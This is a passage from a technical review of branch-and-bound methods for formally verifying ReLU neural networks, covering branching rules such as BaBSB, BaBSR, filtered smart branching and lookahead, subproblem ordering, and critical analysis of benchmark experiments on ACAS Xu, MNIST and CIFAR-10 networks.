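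The number of inputs matters most in choosing between splitting on inputs and splitting on ReLUs. An ACAS Xu network has five inputs, so halving each input's range once produces only 32 boxes. The larger of the two digit classifiers in the 2020 experiments has 784 inputs, far too many to halve every range. Halving just one achieves little, because each unit in the network's first convolutional layer depends on a patch of 4 by 4 pixels, and one pixel therefore affects at most 64 of that layer's 3,136 units. Splitting only on inputs also excludes the network's 4,804 ReLUs, which make up most of the possible choices.

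ReLU splitting can do better than input splitting even when a network has few inputs. Bunel and colleagues found this on synthetic networks they built with at most 25 inputs and strongly correlated units in each layer. When several ReLUs have nearly the same input, fixing one as active or inactive largely determines the state of the others.

### From the longest edge to the best bound

The group's simplest verifier, BaB (short for "branch and bound"), halves the longest edge of the box. This takes almost no computation, but it ignores the network, so an input that hardly affects the output gets as many cuts as one that determines it. In a robustness problem every pixel may vary by the same $\epsilon$, so all the edges start out equally long and the rule gives no basis for choosing among them.

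In strong branching, a technique from integer programming, the verifier tries every possible split, computes lower bounds for the two resulting subproblems (the children) with its usual bounding method, and keeps the split that gives the best bounds. This is far too slow for ReLUs if the bounding method is a linear program. On the smaller digit classifier, with 1,226 ReLUs, one linear program took 0.17 seconds. If all the ReLUs were unstable, a single decision would require 2,452 programs and take about seven minutes. On the larger network, where a program took more than 2 seconds, a decision would take over five hours, while the time limit for a whole property was one hour.

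BaBSB (the last two letters stand for "smart branching") makes strong branching practical on networks with few inputs by using a lower bound that is much faster to compute. It halves each input range in turn, computes this bound for both halves, and scores the split by the smaller of the two. It then makes the split with the highest score. Suppose the current lower bound is $-3$. Cutting $x_1$ would give $-1$ on both halves, while cutting $x_2$ would give $2$ and $-2.8$. BaBSB cuts $x_1$. Cutting $x_2$ would let the verifier discard one half immediately, but the remaining half would be almost as hard as before. Bunel and colleagues mention other possible criteria, such as the larger bound or the product of the two.

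With five inputs, this takes ten fast bounds per decision. The verifier still uses linear programs to compute the bounds for discarding subproblems, so a rough estimate can cause a poor split but not a wrong verdict. BaBSB differs from BaB only in its branching rule, and it needed about a tenth as many subproblems on a sample of 20 ACAS Xu properties.

### A bound from one backward pass

The fast bound comes from Wong and Kolter's 2018 work on robust optimisation. The method works back from the output one layer at a time, replacing the network with a linear function that never exceeds it. When it reaches a ReLU with output $x$, that output appears in the bound as $-\hat{\nu} x$, where $\hat{\nu}$ is the backward coefficient. Under the 2020 paper's sign convention, a positive coefficient means that the bound falls as $x$ rises.

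If the ReLU is active, $x = \hat{x}$ and the coefficient carries over unchanged. If it is inactive, the term vanishes. For an unstable ReLU whose input lies between $l$ and $u$, the method uses two parallel lines:

$$\frac{u}{u-l}\,\hat{x} \;\le\; x \;\le\; \frac{u}{u-l}\,(\hat{x} - l).$$

The upper line is the sloping side of Planet's triangle. The lower line has the same slope but passes through the origin. A positive coefficient calls for the upper line and a negative one for the lower line, so that

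$$-\hat{\nu} x \;\ge\; -\nu \hat{x} + \frac{u\,l}{u-l}\,[\hat{\nu}]_+, \qquad \nu = \frac{u}{u-l}\,\hat{\nu},$$

where $[\hat{\nu}]_+$ equals $\hat{\nu}$ if it is positive and zero otherwise. Since $l$ is negative, the last term can only lower the bound. It is the price of not knowing the ReLU's state. Next, the method replaces $\hat{x}$ with the weighted sum that defines it. This adds $-\nu c$ to the bound, where $c$ is the unit's bias (the constant in the sum), and gives the coefficients for the layer before. When only the inputs remain, each takes whichever end of its range makes the total smallest.

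The toy network shows the whole calculation. Its output is $y = -a - b$, so both backward coefficients are 1. Both ReLUs have inputs between $-4$ and $4$, so the slope is $\tfrac{1}{2}$ and each ReLU costs 2. The bound is therefore

$$y \;\ge\; -\tfrac{1}{2}(x_1 + x_2) - \tfrac{1}{2}(-x_1 - x_2) - 4 = -4,$$

which is the true minimum. On most networks the result is looser than that of the linear program, because the two parallel lines enclose more than the triangle does. But it takes only one backward pass, about as much work as computing a gradient. The values of $l$ and $u$ come from the same method, applied layer by layer with each hidden unit treated as the output of a shorter network.

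### Scoring every ReLU at once

The group's first ReLU-splitting verifier, reluBaB, splits the first unstable ReLU in the earliest layer that has one. Like the longest-edge rule, this requires no extra computation but ignores how much the split will help. The obvious improvement would be to compute a fast bound for both children of every candidate ReLU, as BaBSB does for inputs, but this could take 9,608 backward passes per decision on the larger digit classifier.

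BaBSR ("smart ReLU" branching) scores all the unstable ReLUs in a single pass. It uses the fact that splitting a ReLU changes that ReLU's own terms in the fast bound in a predictable way. While the ReLU is unstable, it contributes $-\nu c + \frac{ul}{u-l}[\hat{\nu}]_+$. If it becomes inactive it contributes nothing, and if it becomes active it contributes $-\hat{\nu} c$. Subtracting the old contribution from each of the new ones gives an estimated gain for each child, and the score is the size of the smaller gain:

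$$s = \left|\, \min\!\left( \frac{u}{u-l}\,\hat{\nu} c,\; \left(\frac{u}{u-l} - 1\right)\hat{\nu} c \right) - \frac{u\,l}{u-l}\,[\hat{\nu}]_+ \right|.$$

The last term estimates how much the bound improves when splitting removes this ReLU's relaxation. The quantity $-ul/(u-l)$ is the height of the triangle above the kink, which is the most by which the relaxed ReLU can exceed the real one, and the coefficient measures how strongly that excess lowers the bound. The minimum estimates how the bias term changes. Its left argument is for the child where the ReLU is inactive, and its right argument is for the child where it is active.

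A ReLU with $l = -2$, $u = 1$, backward coefficient 3 and bias 0.5 has slope $\tfrac{1}{3}$, so its bias terms are 0.5 for the inactive child and $-1$ for the active one. Its relaxation term is $\tfrac{2}{3} \times 3 = 2$. Adding this to each bias term gives estimated gains of 2.5 and 1, and the score is 1. A second ReLU with $l = -1$, $u = 1$, coefficient 1 and no bias has only a relaxation term of $\tfrac{1}{2}$, so it scores 0.5. BaBSR would split the first ReLU.

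The score treats the backward coefficients of every earlier layer as constant, although fixing a ReLU changes them. Bunel and colleagues justify this by observing that, on their data sets, the ReLU's own terms usually account for most of the improvement when the weights within each layer are of similar size. The score also omits how the split tightens the bounds on other ReLUs. In the networks with strongly correlated units, this tightening is most of the benefit, and they found the score nearly useless there.

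The absolute value can also turn an estimated loss into a positive score. If the backward coefficient is negative, the relaxation term is zero and the smaller gain cannot be positive. A ReLU with a large bias can then rank highly because one of its children looks worse.

Bunel and colleagues found that splits in the sparsest convolutional layer (the one whose equivalent weight matrix has the most zeros) seldom raised the overall bound. When a network has a large layer of this kind with a small kernel, BaBSR leaves it out until the scores in the other layers are small. Bunel and colleagues consider the scores uninformative at that point and recommend another method, such as a random choice that favours the less sparse layers.

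After choosing a ReLU, BaBSR sets its lower or upper bound to zero and updates the other intermediate bounds, using the tighter of the results from interval arithmetic and the Wong–Kolter method. It then solves one linear program per child to bound the output. This usually requires more splits than using tight intermediate bounds, but each split takes much less time. On the digit classifiers, the time saved per split outweighed the extra splits.

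### Filtered smart branching

If a crude approximation of strong branching works this well, a better one might work better still. De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2021), in *Improved Branch and Bound for Neural Network Verification via Lagrangian Decomposition*, use the cheap scores only to draw up a shortlist, and then test the shortlisted splits properly. They call the rule filtered smart branching (FSB). It works like this:

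1. Compute two scores for every unstable ReLU in one backward pass: a modified BaBSR score, and a backup score that consists of the relaxation term alone.
2. In each layer, shortlist the ReLU with the highest modified score and the one with the highest backup score.
3. For each shortlisted ReLU, compute fast lower bounds for both children.
4. Split the ReLU whose weaker child has the highest bound.

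On the smallest network in the group's tests, which has 3,172 ReLUs in three hidden layers, FSB shortlists at most six candidates and examines at most twelve children. For each child it takes the better of the Wong–Kolter bound and the bound from CROWN, which Huan Zhang and others published in 2018. CROWN uses the same upper line for an unstable ReLU as Wong–Kolter but a different lower line, with slope 1 if $u$ is at least $-l$ and slope 0 otherwise. By 2021 the group was bounding subproblems with solvers that make many passes over the network, so a few extra passes to choose a split added almost nothing to the running time.

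In the formula as De Palma and colleagues write it, the modified score swaps a maximum for a minimum. They say this favours splits that help both children instead of just one, but the published formulas seem to do the reverse. For the ReLU with estimated gains of 2.5 and 1, the original score is the smaller gain, 1, and the modified score is the larger, 2.5. The larger gain can never be negative, so the modified score avoids the trouble with the absolute value, which may be why it did better on two of the three networks. The fourth step of FSB does compare splits by their weaker child.

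Their experiment used 300 robustness properties, 100 for each of three convolutional networks that classify small colour photographs from the CIFAR-10 data set. Every rule used the same bounding method and had a one-hour limit per property. The averages count each timeout as one hour.

| Network | Rule | Average time | Average number of subproblems | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base (3,172 ReLUs) | BaBSR's rule | 823 s | 146,700 | 20% |
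| | modified score only | 704 s | 125,989 | 17% |
| | FSB | 546 s | 85,434 | 12% |
| Wide (6,244 ReLUs) | BaBSR's rule | 524 s | 67,496 | 11% |
| | modified score only | 300 s | 38,477 | 6% |
| | FSB | 247 s | 20,324 | 6% |
| Deep (6,756 ReLUs) | BaBSR's rule | 234 s | 15,443 | 4% |
| | modified score only | 256 s | 13,573 | 4% |
| | FSB | 32 s | 1,702 | 0% |

FSB cut the average time by a third on the Base network, by about half on the Wide network and by a factor of seven on the Deep network. But fewer subproblems do not always save time. On the Deep network, the modified score on its own produced a smaller tree but tended to choose ReLUs in earlier layers, so the verifier had to recompute more intermediate bounds, which took more time than the smaller tree saved.

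The choice of properties may have favoured FSB somewhat. Lu and Kumar had assembled them for their own learned branching rule, using a binary search to set each perturbation size so that the problem had a certain difficulty for BaBSR. Problems chosen because they are hard for one rule can be easier for another. But this probably does not explain a reduction as large as the ninefold one in subproblems on the Deep network. FSB also did slightly better than the learned rule, which the search had not targeted.

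### Looking two splits ahead

FSB was still the standard rule in α,β-CROWN, a leading GPU verifier, when Davis, Zhou and colleagues published *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification* in July 2026. They point out that FSB tries each shortlisted split but not the splits that would follow it, so it can miss a ReLU that looks unpromising but sets up a very good second split.

Davis and colleagues' procedure also starts from a shortlist. For each candidate, it makes the split provisionally, splits another ReLU in each child, chosen by a fast rule, and propagates bounds through the resulting subproblems. It then scores the outcome and restores the verifier's earlier state before trying the next candidate. FSB is the special case that stops after one split and applies the procedure at every decision. Looking two splits ahead takes more computation, so Davis and colleagues do it only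 for the first five levels or rounds of the tree, then return to the ordinary rule.

They tested the idea in two very different verifiers. One was Marabou, a CPU tool based on SMT solving, where the score counts how many other ReLUs become fixed. If a split fixes $p$ ReLUs in one child and $q$ in the other, its score is

$$\frac{p\,q}{p + q + 1}.$$

A split that fixes nine in one child and one in the other scores about 0.8, while a split that fixes five in each scores about 2.3, so the formula favors balanced splits. In α,β-CROWN, the score measures how much the bounds improve and combines the two children's improvements in a similar way.

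The trial splits can also prove facts that hold whichever split the verifier finally makes. If some other ReLU is active in both children of a trial split, it must be active throughout the parent. Marabou keeps such facts. Davis and colleagues left them out of α,β-CROWN because CROWN uses $l$ and $u$ to pick its lower line, so a tighter range can switch the line and loosen the final bound.

The abstract reports up to 57% more solved problems. That figure comes from one Marabou benchmark, a set of 235 properties defined by patterns of neuron activation, where adding lookahead to the BaBSR rule raised the number solved from 30 to 47. Across all six Marabou benchmarks, which contain 2,355 problems, lookahead raised the number solved from 1,192 to 1,228 (3%) with BaBSR and from 1,174 to 1,201 with Marabou's own "pseudo-impact" rule.

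The large gain also looks fragile. When Davis and colleagues changed the setting labeled "lookahead depth" from 5 to either 4 or 6 in their ablation, the verifier solved 36 of the activation-pattern problems instead of 47. That is still more than 30, but a real effect of looking further ahead should not peak so sharply at one value.

The comparison with FSB in α,β-CROWN is the more relevant test. On 1,072 robustness problems for six image classifiers, lookahead solved 619 and FSB solved 617. On problems that needed branch-and-bound and where the property held, lookahead reduced the average time by 8% to 22%, depending on the network. This consistent but modest improvement suggests that FSB already gets most of the benefit available from choosing ReLUs better on these networks.

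Lookahead saves time mainly on hard problems. On one easy problem, it increased Marabou's solving time from 0.22 to 2.48 seconds, nearly all of it spent on trial splits. On a hard one, it cut the time from 538 seconds to 66, including 7 seconds for the lookahead itself.

### Which subproblem comes next?

The verifier also has to choose which subproblem to split next. This order matters mainly when the property is false. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (Zhang, Bandara and colleagues, 2025) presents Oliva, a verifier built around this choice.

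Oliva ranks each unresolved subproblem by how likely it seems to contain a counterexample:

$$\lambda\,\frac{\text{depth}}{K} + (1 - \lambda)\,\frac{\hat{p}}{\hat{p}_{\min}}.$$

Here $K$ is the number of ReLUs in the network, $\hat{p}$ is the subproblem's lower bound and $\hat{p}_{\min}$ is the lowest such bound. The weight $\lambda$ is 0.5 by default. A subproblem deep in the tree has fewer relaxed ReLUs, so a negative bound there is less likely to be a false alarm. A very negative bound suggests the real output may go below zero too.

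The greedy version of Oliva always takes the subproblem with the highest rank. The other version is based on simulated annealing, a search method that makes many random moves at first and fewer later. Early in the search, this version sometimes takes a lower-ranked subproblem in case the ranking is misleading.

Zhang and colleagues ran both versions on 690 robustness problems with a limit of 1,000 seconds. The problems covered two digit classifiers and the Base, Wide and Deep networks from the FSB experiment. The greedy version solved 539 problems and the annealing version 510. Their baseline, which uses the same bounds and branching rule but takes subproblems in order of arrival, solved 276. NeuralSAT solved 343 and α,β-CROWN 307.

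Oliva's advertised speed-up of up to 80 times is its largest over that baseline on any single problem, and the median was 2.2 times. As one would expect, the gains came on false properties, and on true ones Oliva was about as fast as the baseline. The comparison with α,β-CROWN is weak evidence, because α,β-CROWN depends on a GPU for its speed, and Zhang and colleagues describe a machine with eight CPU cores and don't mention a GPU. α,β-CROWN also usually runs an adversarial attack before splitting, so a better order can help only with the counterexamples that the attack misses.

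The baseline is also weaker than it sounds. Zhang and colleagues call first come, first served the classic form of branch-and-bound, but the Oxford group's implementation had always taken the subproblem with the smallest lower bound. Oliva's greedy rule does the same when $\lambda = 0$. In a test on 25 problems from the Wide network, the average speed-up over the baseline was at least 3.4 for every value of $\lambda$ they tried, including 0, and reached 4.7 at the best value. The order the Oxford group already used therefore gives most of the gain on those problems.

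## What did the group's comparative experiments show?

All of these verifiers can take exponential time in the worst case, so Bunel and colleagues argue that a meaningful comparison has to be experimental. Their 2020 article extended their 2018 conference paper's comparison to convolutional networks, synthetic networks and more rival tools.

### Six data sets and one processor core

Each verifier ran on a single core of a desktop processor with 20 GB of memory. The time limit per property was two hours, or one hour for the two sets of digit classifiers, which contain 2,200 properties in total. A verifier that reported a property as false had to produce a counterexample. If the counterexample was invalid, Bunel and colleagues counted the property as unsolved, even if it was actually false.

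The group ran the public versions of Reluplex and Planet. They found no open-source version of the big-M approach, so they wrote their own, MIPplanet, which passes the problem to Gurobi, a commercial solver, with intermediate bounds computed from Planet's relaxation. A cruder baseline, BlackBox, passes the ReLU constraints to Gurobi unchanged and leaves the relaxation to the solver. The group's own methods were BaB, BaBSB, reluBaB, BaBSR and BaBSRL, a version of BaBSR that uses linear programs to tighten one layer's intermediate bounds after each split.

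| Data set | Properties | Networks | What it tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| CollisionDetection | 500 | 6 inputs, hidden layers of 40 and 19 units | accuracy on borderline properties |
| ACAS | 188 | 5 inputs, 6 layers of 50 units | deeper networks |
| PCAMNIST | 27 | 5 to 784 inputs, 2 to 7 layers | the effect of size and margin |
| Reduced Robust MNIST | 1,200 | 784 inputs, 1,226 ReLUs | branching, with fast linear programs |
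| Robust MNIST | 1,000 | 784 inputs, 4,804 ReLUs | a larger convolutional network |
| TwinStream | 81 | 5 to 25 inputs, 2 to 5 layers | strongly correlated units |

CollisionDetection comes from Ehlers, the developer of Planet. Its network predicts whether two vehicles will collide, and its properties come from a binary search for the size of the region around a training example in which the prediction stays the same. Some of these properties are therefore only just true or only just false, so a small numerical error can lead to the wrong verdict.

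The group built PCAMNIST to vary one factor at a time. Its networks receive a handwritten digit reduced to a few principal components (the directions in which the images vary most) and decide whether the digit is odd or even. The base network has 10 inputs and four layers of 25 units, and each other problem changes one parameter. The property limits how far the "odd" score can exceed the "even" score, and moving that limit makes the property true or false by any chosen margin.

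TwinStream networks contain two copies of the same random network, which receive the same input. The last layer subtracts one copy's output from the other's and adds a positive constant $m$. The output is therefore always $m$, so the property "the output is positive" is true by construction. In a relaxation that treats each ReLU separately, the two copies' outputs need not cancel, because a ReLU in one copy can take a different value inside the triangle from its twin in the other. The 81 problems combine three values each for the number of inputs, the depth, the width and $m$.

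For the digit classifiers, the group paired random test images with seven perturbation sizes per network. The sizes ran from 0.11 to 0.14 on the reduced network and from 0.14 to 0.175 on the more robust full network. This made difficulty vary within each network, whereas earlier convolutional tests had usually fixed a single size, so difficulty depended mainly on the network.

### Fewer subproblems, each more expensive

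CollisionDetection was too easy to show much difference between most of the verifiers, which solved all 500 properties in about ten seconds. reluBaB was much slower, and BlackBox returned several false counterexamples.

On ACAS, Reluplex was the best of the older methods and solved 79.26% of the properties (149 of 188) within two hours each. BaBSB solved 98.40% (185) within one hour, and it reached Reluplex's total about a hundred times faster.

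It did this while working through subproblems far more slowly than its rivals. Bunel and colleagues measured the average time per subproblem on a sample of 20 ACAS properties. The last column of the table below shows how many subproblems would fit into two hours at that speed.

| Verifier | Time per subproblem | Subproblems in two hours |
|---|---|---|
| BaB | 2.11 s | 3,400 |
| BaBSB | 1.81 s | 4,000 |
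| reluBaB | 1.69 s | 4,300 |
| Reluplex | 0.30 s | 24,000 |
| MIPplanet | 0.017 s | 420,000 |
| Planet | 0.0015 s | 4,800,000 |

Planet was by far the fastest per subproblem, but it solved fewer properties than BaBSB. BaBSB spends most of its time solving linear programs to recompute the intermediate bounds, and on ACAS, solving them saved more work than it required.

BaBSB and BaB differ only in how they choose which input range to halve, and this choice accounts for a significant part of BaBSB's lead. BaB splits inputs and reluBaB splits ReLUs, both using a naive rule, and they performed about equally well. That result is weak evidence about input splitting in general, because the group left BaBSR, its better rule for ReLUs, out of the ACAS experiment. They reasoned that verifying small networks benefits from tight intermediate bounds, which BaBSR does not compute.

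Bunel and colleagues attribute reluBaB's lead over Planet to rebuilding the relaxation for every subproblem, and support this with a separate measurement. They repeatedly shrank a box around the point where a network reaches its minimum, and computed the lower bound both with a completely rebuilt relaxation and with the original relaxation, changing only the input limits. Rebuilding gave clearly better bounds, and the advantage was greater on a deep ACAS network than on a shallow CollisionDetection one.

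But better bounds cannot explain the whole gap. Planet solved none of the false ACAS properties, whereas the group's methods found counterexamples very quickly. About a quarter of such properties are false: *The Second International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2021)* (Bak, Liu and Johnson, 2021) reports that the best verifiers found 47 counterexamples in an almost identical set of 186 ACAS properties. reluBaB tests random inputs in every subproblem, while Planet looks for counterexamples only after assigning a state to every ReLU, so some of reluBaB's lead over Planet comes from looking earlier.

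In an appendix to the 2020 article, Bunel and colleagues ran a cleaner test of the bounds by giving Gurobi the same integer program with different intermediate bounds. On ACAS, Gurobi was much slower with bounds from interval arithmetic than with bounds from Planet's relaxation. Only the bounds differed, so they caused the slowdown.

### Where the group's methods lost

The methods that did best on ACAS did poorly on images. Bunel and colleagues first screened the other verifiers on the properties that MIPplanet could solve within 100 seconds, giving each the same time limit. Planet, Reluplex, Neurify and reluBaB timed out on all of them. BaBSB solved some, but far fewer than MIPplanet.

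The amount of computation each method needs explains much of this. BaBSB computes two fast bounds per input, so each split on a 784-pixel image requires 1,568 bounds. reluBaB solves two linear programs for each hidden unit to rebuild its intermediate bounds, which could take seven minutes per subproblem even on the reduced network. Bunel and colleagues conclude that a verifier with limited computing time may gain more from good branching than from a tighter relaxation, although reluBaB's success on ACAS might suggest the opposite.

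Only BaBSR and ERAN, a verifier from ETH Zurich that combines abstract interpretation with integer programming, passed the screening. The group then ran these two and MIPplanet on all 2,200 properties. To keep the comparison fair, they gave MIPplanet the same intermediate bounds as BaBSR, since the tighter ones it normally uses would have taken too long to compute.

On the full network, BaBSR clearly outperformed MIPplanet at every level of difficulty, and its lead was widest on false properties. ERAN came second on the full network but last on the reduced one. On the reduced network, BaBSR was much faster on easy properties, but its lead shrank as difficulty increased, and MIPplanet did slightly better on the hardest properties.

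Bunel and colleagues suspect that BaBSR's scores stop being informative after many splits. The reduced network's linear programs are quick to solve, so BaBSR can make thousands of splits in an hour and reach that point. On the full network it could make at most a tenth as many, and the scores may have stayed useful until time ran out. This explanation fits both results, but they did not test it. They could have tested it by giving BaBSR much more time on the full network and seeing whether MIPplanet caught up.

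The group's methods lost most clearly on TwinStream, where MIPplanet did best and BaB and BaBSB did worst. BaB and BaBSB split the inputs into boxes, which must become small enough for the relaxation error to fall below $m$, and this splitting does not link the two copies. Among the group's ReLU-splitting methods, BaBSR did badly because its score is unreliable when units are strongly correlated, and reluBaB did badly because it spent too long on each subproblem. BaBSRL, which tightens one layer at a time, did better than either. Bunel and colleagues expect it to beat MIPplanet on large networks with correlated layers, but they did not test any.

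PCAMNIST gave less surprising results. Verification took longer for wider networks, networks with more inputs, and properties with a small margin, whether true or false. Nearly all the verifiers slowed down on the same problems, which suggests that the difficulty comes from the problems rather than from a particular method. As on the reduced digit classifier, BaBSR did better than MIPplanet on easy problems and worse on hard ones. The group warns against generalising from PCAMNIST because it has only 27 networks.

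### Was the comparison fair?

The most obvious flaw is that Reluplex and Planet used GLPK, a free linear-programming solver, while the other methods used Gurobi, which is usually faster. Bunel and colleagues remind readers to take this difference into account. They kept GLPK because they preferred to run the two tools as published.

The choice of solver could have changed how many properties Reluplex solved in two hours, but it probably did not decide the overall result on ACAS, because MIPplanet also used Gurobi and still solved fewer properties than Reluplex. It does not affect the comparison between BaBSB and BaB, which share a solver and most of their code. The evidence for smart branching is therefore stronger than the evidence for the "hundred times faster" figure, which combines the effects of branching, bounds, counterexample search and software.

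The group also made or selected 2,308 of the 2,996 properties and implemented many of the methods compared, including MIPplanet, one of the main rivals to its own methods. But it did not choose only tests that favoured its methods. TwinStream was so unfavourable to them that it seems more useful for diagnosing their weaknesses, and their large win on ACAS came on properties that Katz and colleagues had published. Bunel and colleagues also acknowledge that TwinStream's random weights may not represent networks in real use.

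Both digit classifiers were trained with Wong and Kolter's method, which adjusts the weights to make the Wong–Kolter bound tight. BaBSR uses the same bound to score splits, so it may have chosen better splits on these networks than it would have on networks trained in the ordinary way. The article does not discuss this possibility. The 2,200 properties also concern only these two networks, so they are weaker evidence about networks in general than the same number of properties spread across many networks would be.

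The screening test used only properties that MIPplanet could solve quickly, so it could unfairly exclude a verifier that did well on other problems. Its 100-second limit also penalised methods that start slowly. reluBaB and BaBSB failed so badly, and for such clear reasons, that they would very likely have failed a fairer test too, but this is less certain for Neurify.

All the networks were small, even by the standards of 2020. The largest had 4,804 ReLUs. Bunel and colleagues say in one passage that solving a single linear program on it took more than two seconds, and in another that it took more than five. They identify the linear-programming solver as the main obstacle to verifying larger networks. They call for a solver that exploits the structure of neural networks, and suggest using graphics processors to compute intermediate bounds.

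The article's code and data are public, so other researchers can repeat the comparison with a different solver or a longer time limit.

### From a training set to a shared benchmark

Lu and Kumar (2019) created the group's most widely used data set for a later project, *Neural Network Branching for Neural Network Verification*, because they needed hard problems to test a learned branching rule on. They moved from digits to CIFAR-10 photographs and trained the Base, Wide and Deep networks with Wong and Kolter's method. Wide has twice as many filters as Base in each convolutional layer, and Deep has four convolutional layers instead of two.

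Each property concerns one photograph and one wrong label, picked at random, and requires that the correct label always score higher than the wrong one. Lu and Kumar chose a perturbation size for each photograph. If the size is too small, nearly every ReLU is stable and the proof is easy, and if it is too large, a counterexample is easy to find. They used binary search to find sizes in between, running BaBSR with a one-hour limit at each step. They kept only properties that BaBSR proved or failed to settle in time, so the set mostly tests a verifier's ability to prove properties.

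For the Base network this produced 1,666 properties. Lu and Kumar classed 467 as easy (BaBSR took less than 800 seconds), 773 as medium and 426 as hard (more than 2,400 seconds). They warn that BaBSR's timeout rates on the easy and medium groups cannot be compared with those of other methods, because BaBSR's own running times define the groups.

De Palma and colleagues later tested FSB on a subset of this data that they called "OVAL". Its perturbation sizes vary widely, and on the Base network the largest is about four times the smallest.

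An OVAL data set was also part of the first VNN-COMP in 2020. It was a "friendly competition" without a winner, according to *First Three Years of the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP)* (2023), and only one of the eight teams entered all three categories. SAIL (2020), a group at Imperial College London that entered two tools, said the competition's main aim was to standardise and share benchmarks.

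Researchers outside Oxford were using the data by the end of 2020. In *Fast and Complete*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) tested their verifier on the same networks and properties. They list the Deep network as having 3,756 ReLUs, probably a misprint, since its layer sizes add up to 6,756.

The early reuse came mainly from two groups of researchers. When the Oxford team proposed a new version of the data for the 2021 competition, it cited nine recent works that had used the earlier version. Seven were by members of the Oxford group, and the other two, including *Fast and Complete*, were by the researchers behind α,β-CROWN.

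The new version, OVAL21, corrected the main bias in the old one. As Bak and colleagues describe it, the team no longer used BaBSR to set the difficulty. For each photograph it ran two searches:

1. Find the largest perturbation size at which a standard adversarial attack still fails.
2. Find the smallest size at which bounds from the triangle relaxation, without any splitting, fail to prove robustness.

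The final size lies two thirds of the way from the smaller result to the larger. If the relaxation stops working at 2/255 and the attack starts to succeed just above 5/255, the property uses 4/255. At that size, neither a quick attack nor a single bound is likely to settle the property. Each property now covers all nine wrong labels instead of one, and the time limit fell from an hour to 12 minutes. The team drew ten photographs per network, so the benchmark has only 30 properties.

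In 2021, verifiers' results on the OVAL21 benchmark varied widely. Oxford's tool and α,β-CROWN each solved 14 of the 30 properties, VeriNet solved 13, ERAN 8, Marabou 6 and nnenum 3. NNV reported 16 proofs but received a negative score because of wrong answers. The Oxford team had proposed the benchmark, which may have given its tool an advantage, although the tool beat α,β-CROWN only on speed.

On ACAS, by contrast, little separated the leading tools. Six of them solved at least 183 of the 186 properties, with a limit of 116 seconds per property. Within three years, better algorithms and much stronger hardware had left the leading tools differing mainly in speed on one of the group's 2018 tests. The original OVAL properties were becoming easier to solve too, since De Palma and colleagues' verifier had already solved all 100 of those for the Deep network within its one-hour limit.

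*The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)* (2022) lists OVAL21 again, with the same networks and time limit. Zhang and colleagues were still using the three networks in 2025, for 512 of the 690 problems in their Oliva experiment. Those 512 problems involved 53 photographs each for Base and Wide and 40 for Deep, so they were not simply the competition's 30 properties.

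Verifiers still performed differently on the Base, Wide and Deep networks in that experiment. Oliva's greedy version solved 232 more problems than α,β-CROWN overall. Only 178 of the 690 problems used other networks, so at least 54 of that difference must come from these three. But α,β-CROWN apparently ran without the graphics processor it was designed for, so the result does not show that these networks are still hard for the fastest verifiers on their usual hardware.

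## Can a neural network learn where to split?

Lu and Kumar created the OVAL properties for a branching rule that is itself a neural network. In *Neural Network Branching for Neural Network Verification*, they trained it to pick the ReLU that strong branching would pick, but with a small fraction of the computation.

### Why imitate strong branching?

Strong branching usually gives small search trees, but it is as impractical on the CIFAR-10 networks as it was on the digit classifiers. A typical subproblem on the Base network has about 1,300 unstable ReLUs. Computing both children's bounds for 140 of them took roughly 200 seconds, so trying all 1,300 would take about half an hour. The trained network takes 0.02 seconds per decision on the Base network and 0.08 seconds on the Deep network, where a single linear program takes nearly ten seconds.

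If the network learns to imitate the slow rule, the rule only has to run in advance, to produce training examples. As with BaBSR, a poor choice of split can lengthen the search but cannot cause a wrong verdict.

Researchers in integer programming had already trained programs to imitate strong branching. Gasse and colleagues, working at the same time as Lu and Kumar, used the same kind of model, built on a graph that links a problem's variables to its constraints. Lu and Kumar object that this model treats all constraints alike and updates them all at once, so it makes poor use of the layers of the network being verified.

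### The verified network as a graph

A graph neural network takes a graph as input. It keeps a vector for each node and repeatedly updates that vector using the vectors of neighbouring nodes. Lu and Kumar use the network being verified as the graph, with its inputs, ReLUs and output as the nodes and its weights as the edges.

Each ReLU's node also has features that describe the current subproblem, including the ReLU's bias, its intermediate bounds $l$ and $u$, and the height of its relaxation triangle above the kink, $-ul/(u-l)$. Others come from the linear program that the verifier has just solved to bound the output: the solution's values for the ReLU's input and output, and the dual values, which measure how much the bound would change if a constraint were slightly looser.

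The calculation goes like this:

1. Set every node's vector, which has 64 entries, to zero.
2. Go forward through the network one layer at a time. For each ReLU, add up the previous layer's vectors, multiplied by the weights that connect them to this ReLU.
3. Multiply the sum by $u/(u-l)$ if the ReLU is unstable, by 1 if it is active and by 0 if it is inactive. A small trained network combines the result with the ReLU's features to give its new vector.
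4. Go backward from the output in the same way, using the vectors of the next layer.
5. Repeat both passes once. Another small trained network then turns each unstable ReLU's vector into a score, and the verifier splits the ReLU with the highest score.

The forward pass follows the order in which a verifier computes intermediate bounds. The method also needs a backward pass because splitting a ReLU changes the relaxations in later layers. The factor $u/(u-l)$ is the slope of the Wong–Kolter bound, so the method resembles BaBSR's scoring pass, with trained functions in place of a fixed formula.

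All the ReLUs share the same small trained networks, so the number of trained parameters does not depend on the size of the network being verified. A graph network trained on Base can therefore also run on Wide or Deep.

### Training examples and loss

To label an example, Lu and Kumar measure how much each split helps. If the subproblem has lower bound $L < 0$ and its children have bounds $L_1$ and $L_2$, the relative improvement is

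$$m = \frac{\min(L_1, 0) + \min(L_2, 0) - 2L}{-2L}.$$

The measure $m$ is 0 if neither bound rises and 1 if the verifier can discard both children. Bounds above zero count as zero, because raising them further achieves nothing. Suppose $L = -3$. A split that gives $-1$ and $-1$ has $m = 0.67$, and one that gives $1$ and $-1.5$ has $m = 0.75$. The second split ranks higher by this measure, but would rank lower by BaBSB's criterion, which uses only the weaker child. Lu and Kumar also tried using the smaller or the larger of the two bounds, and found that this average worked best.

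The examples came from 565 random CIFAR-10 photographs, and all concerned the Base network. Lu and Kumar set the perturbation sizes using BaBSR with an 800-second limit, so most of the properties were easy. For a quarter of the properties that BaBSR could solve, they ran the whole search with strong branching. For the others, they alternated up to ten quickly computed splits with one strong-branching decision, so the examples would cover early and late stages of a search. This gave 17,958 training examples and 5,923 validation examples.

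Trying every ReLU would have taken too much computation, even offline, so each example covers about 140 of them, including the ones BaBSR ranks highest and a random selection from every layer.

The graph network does not have to predict $m$ itself. Lu and Kumar sort the tested ReLUs into ten classes by their improvement, and for every pair from different classes they apply the loss

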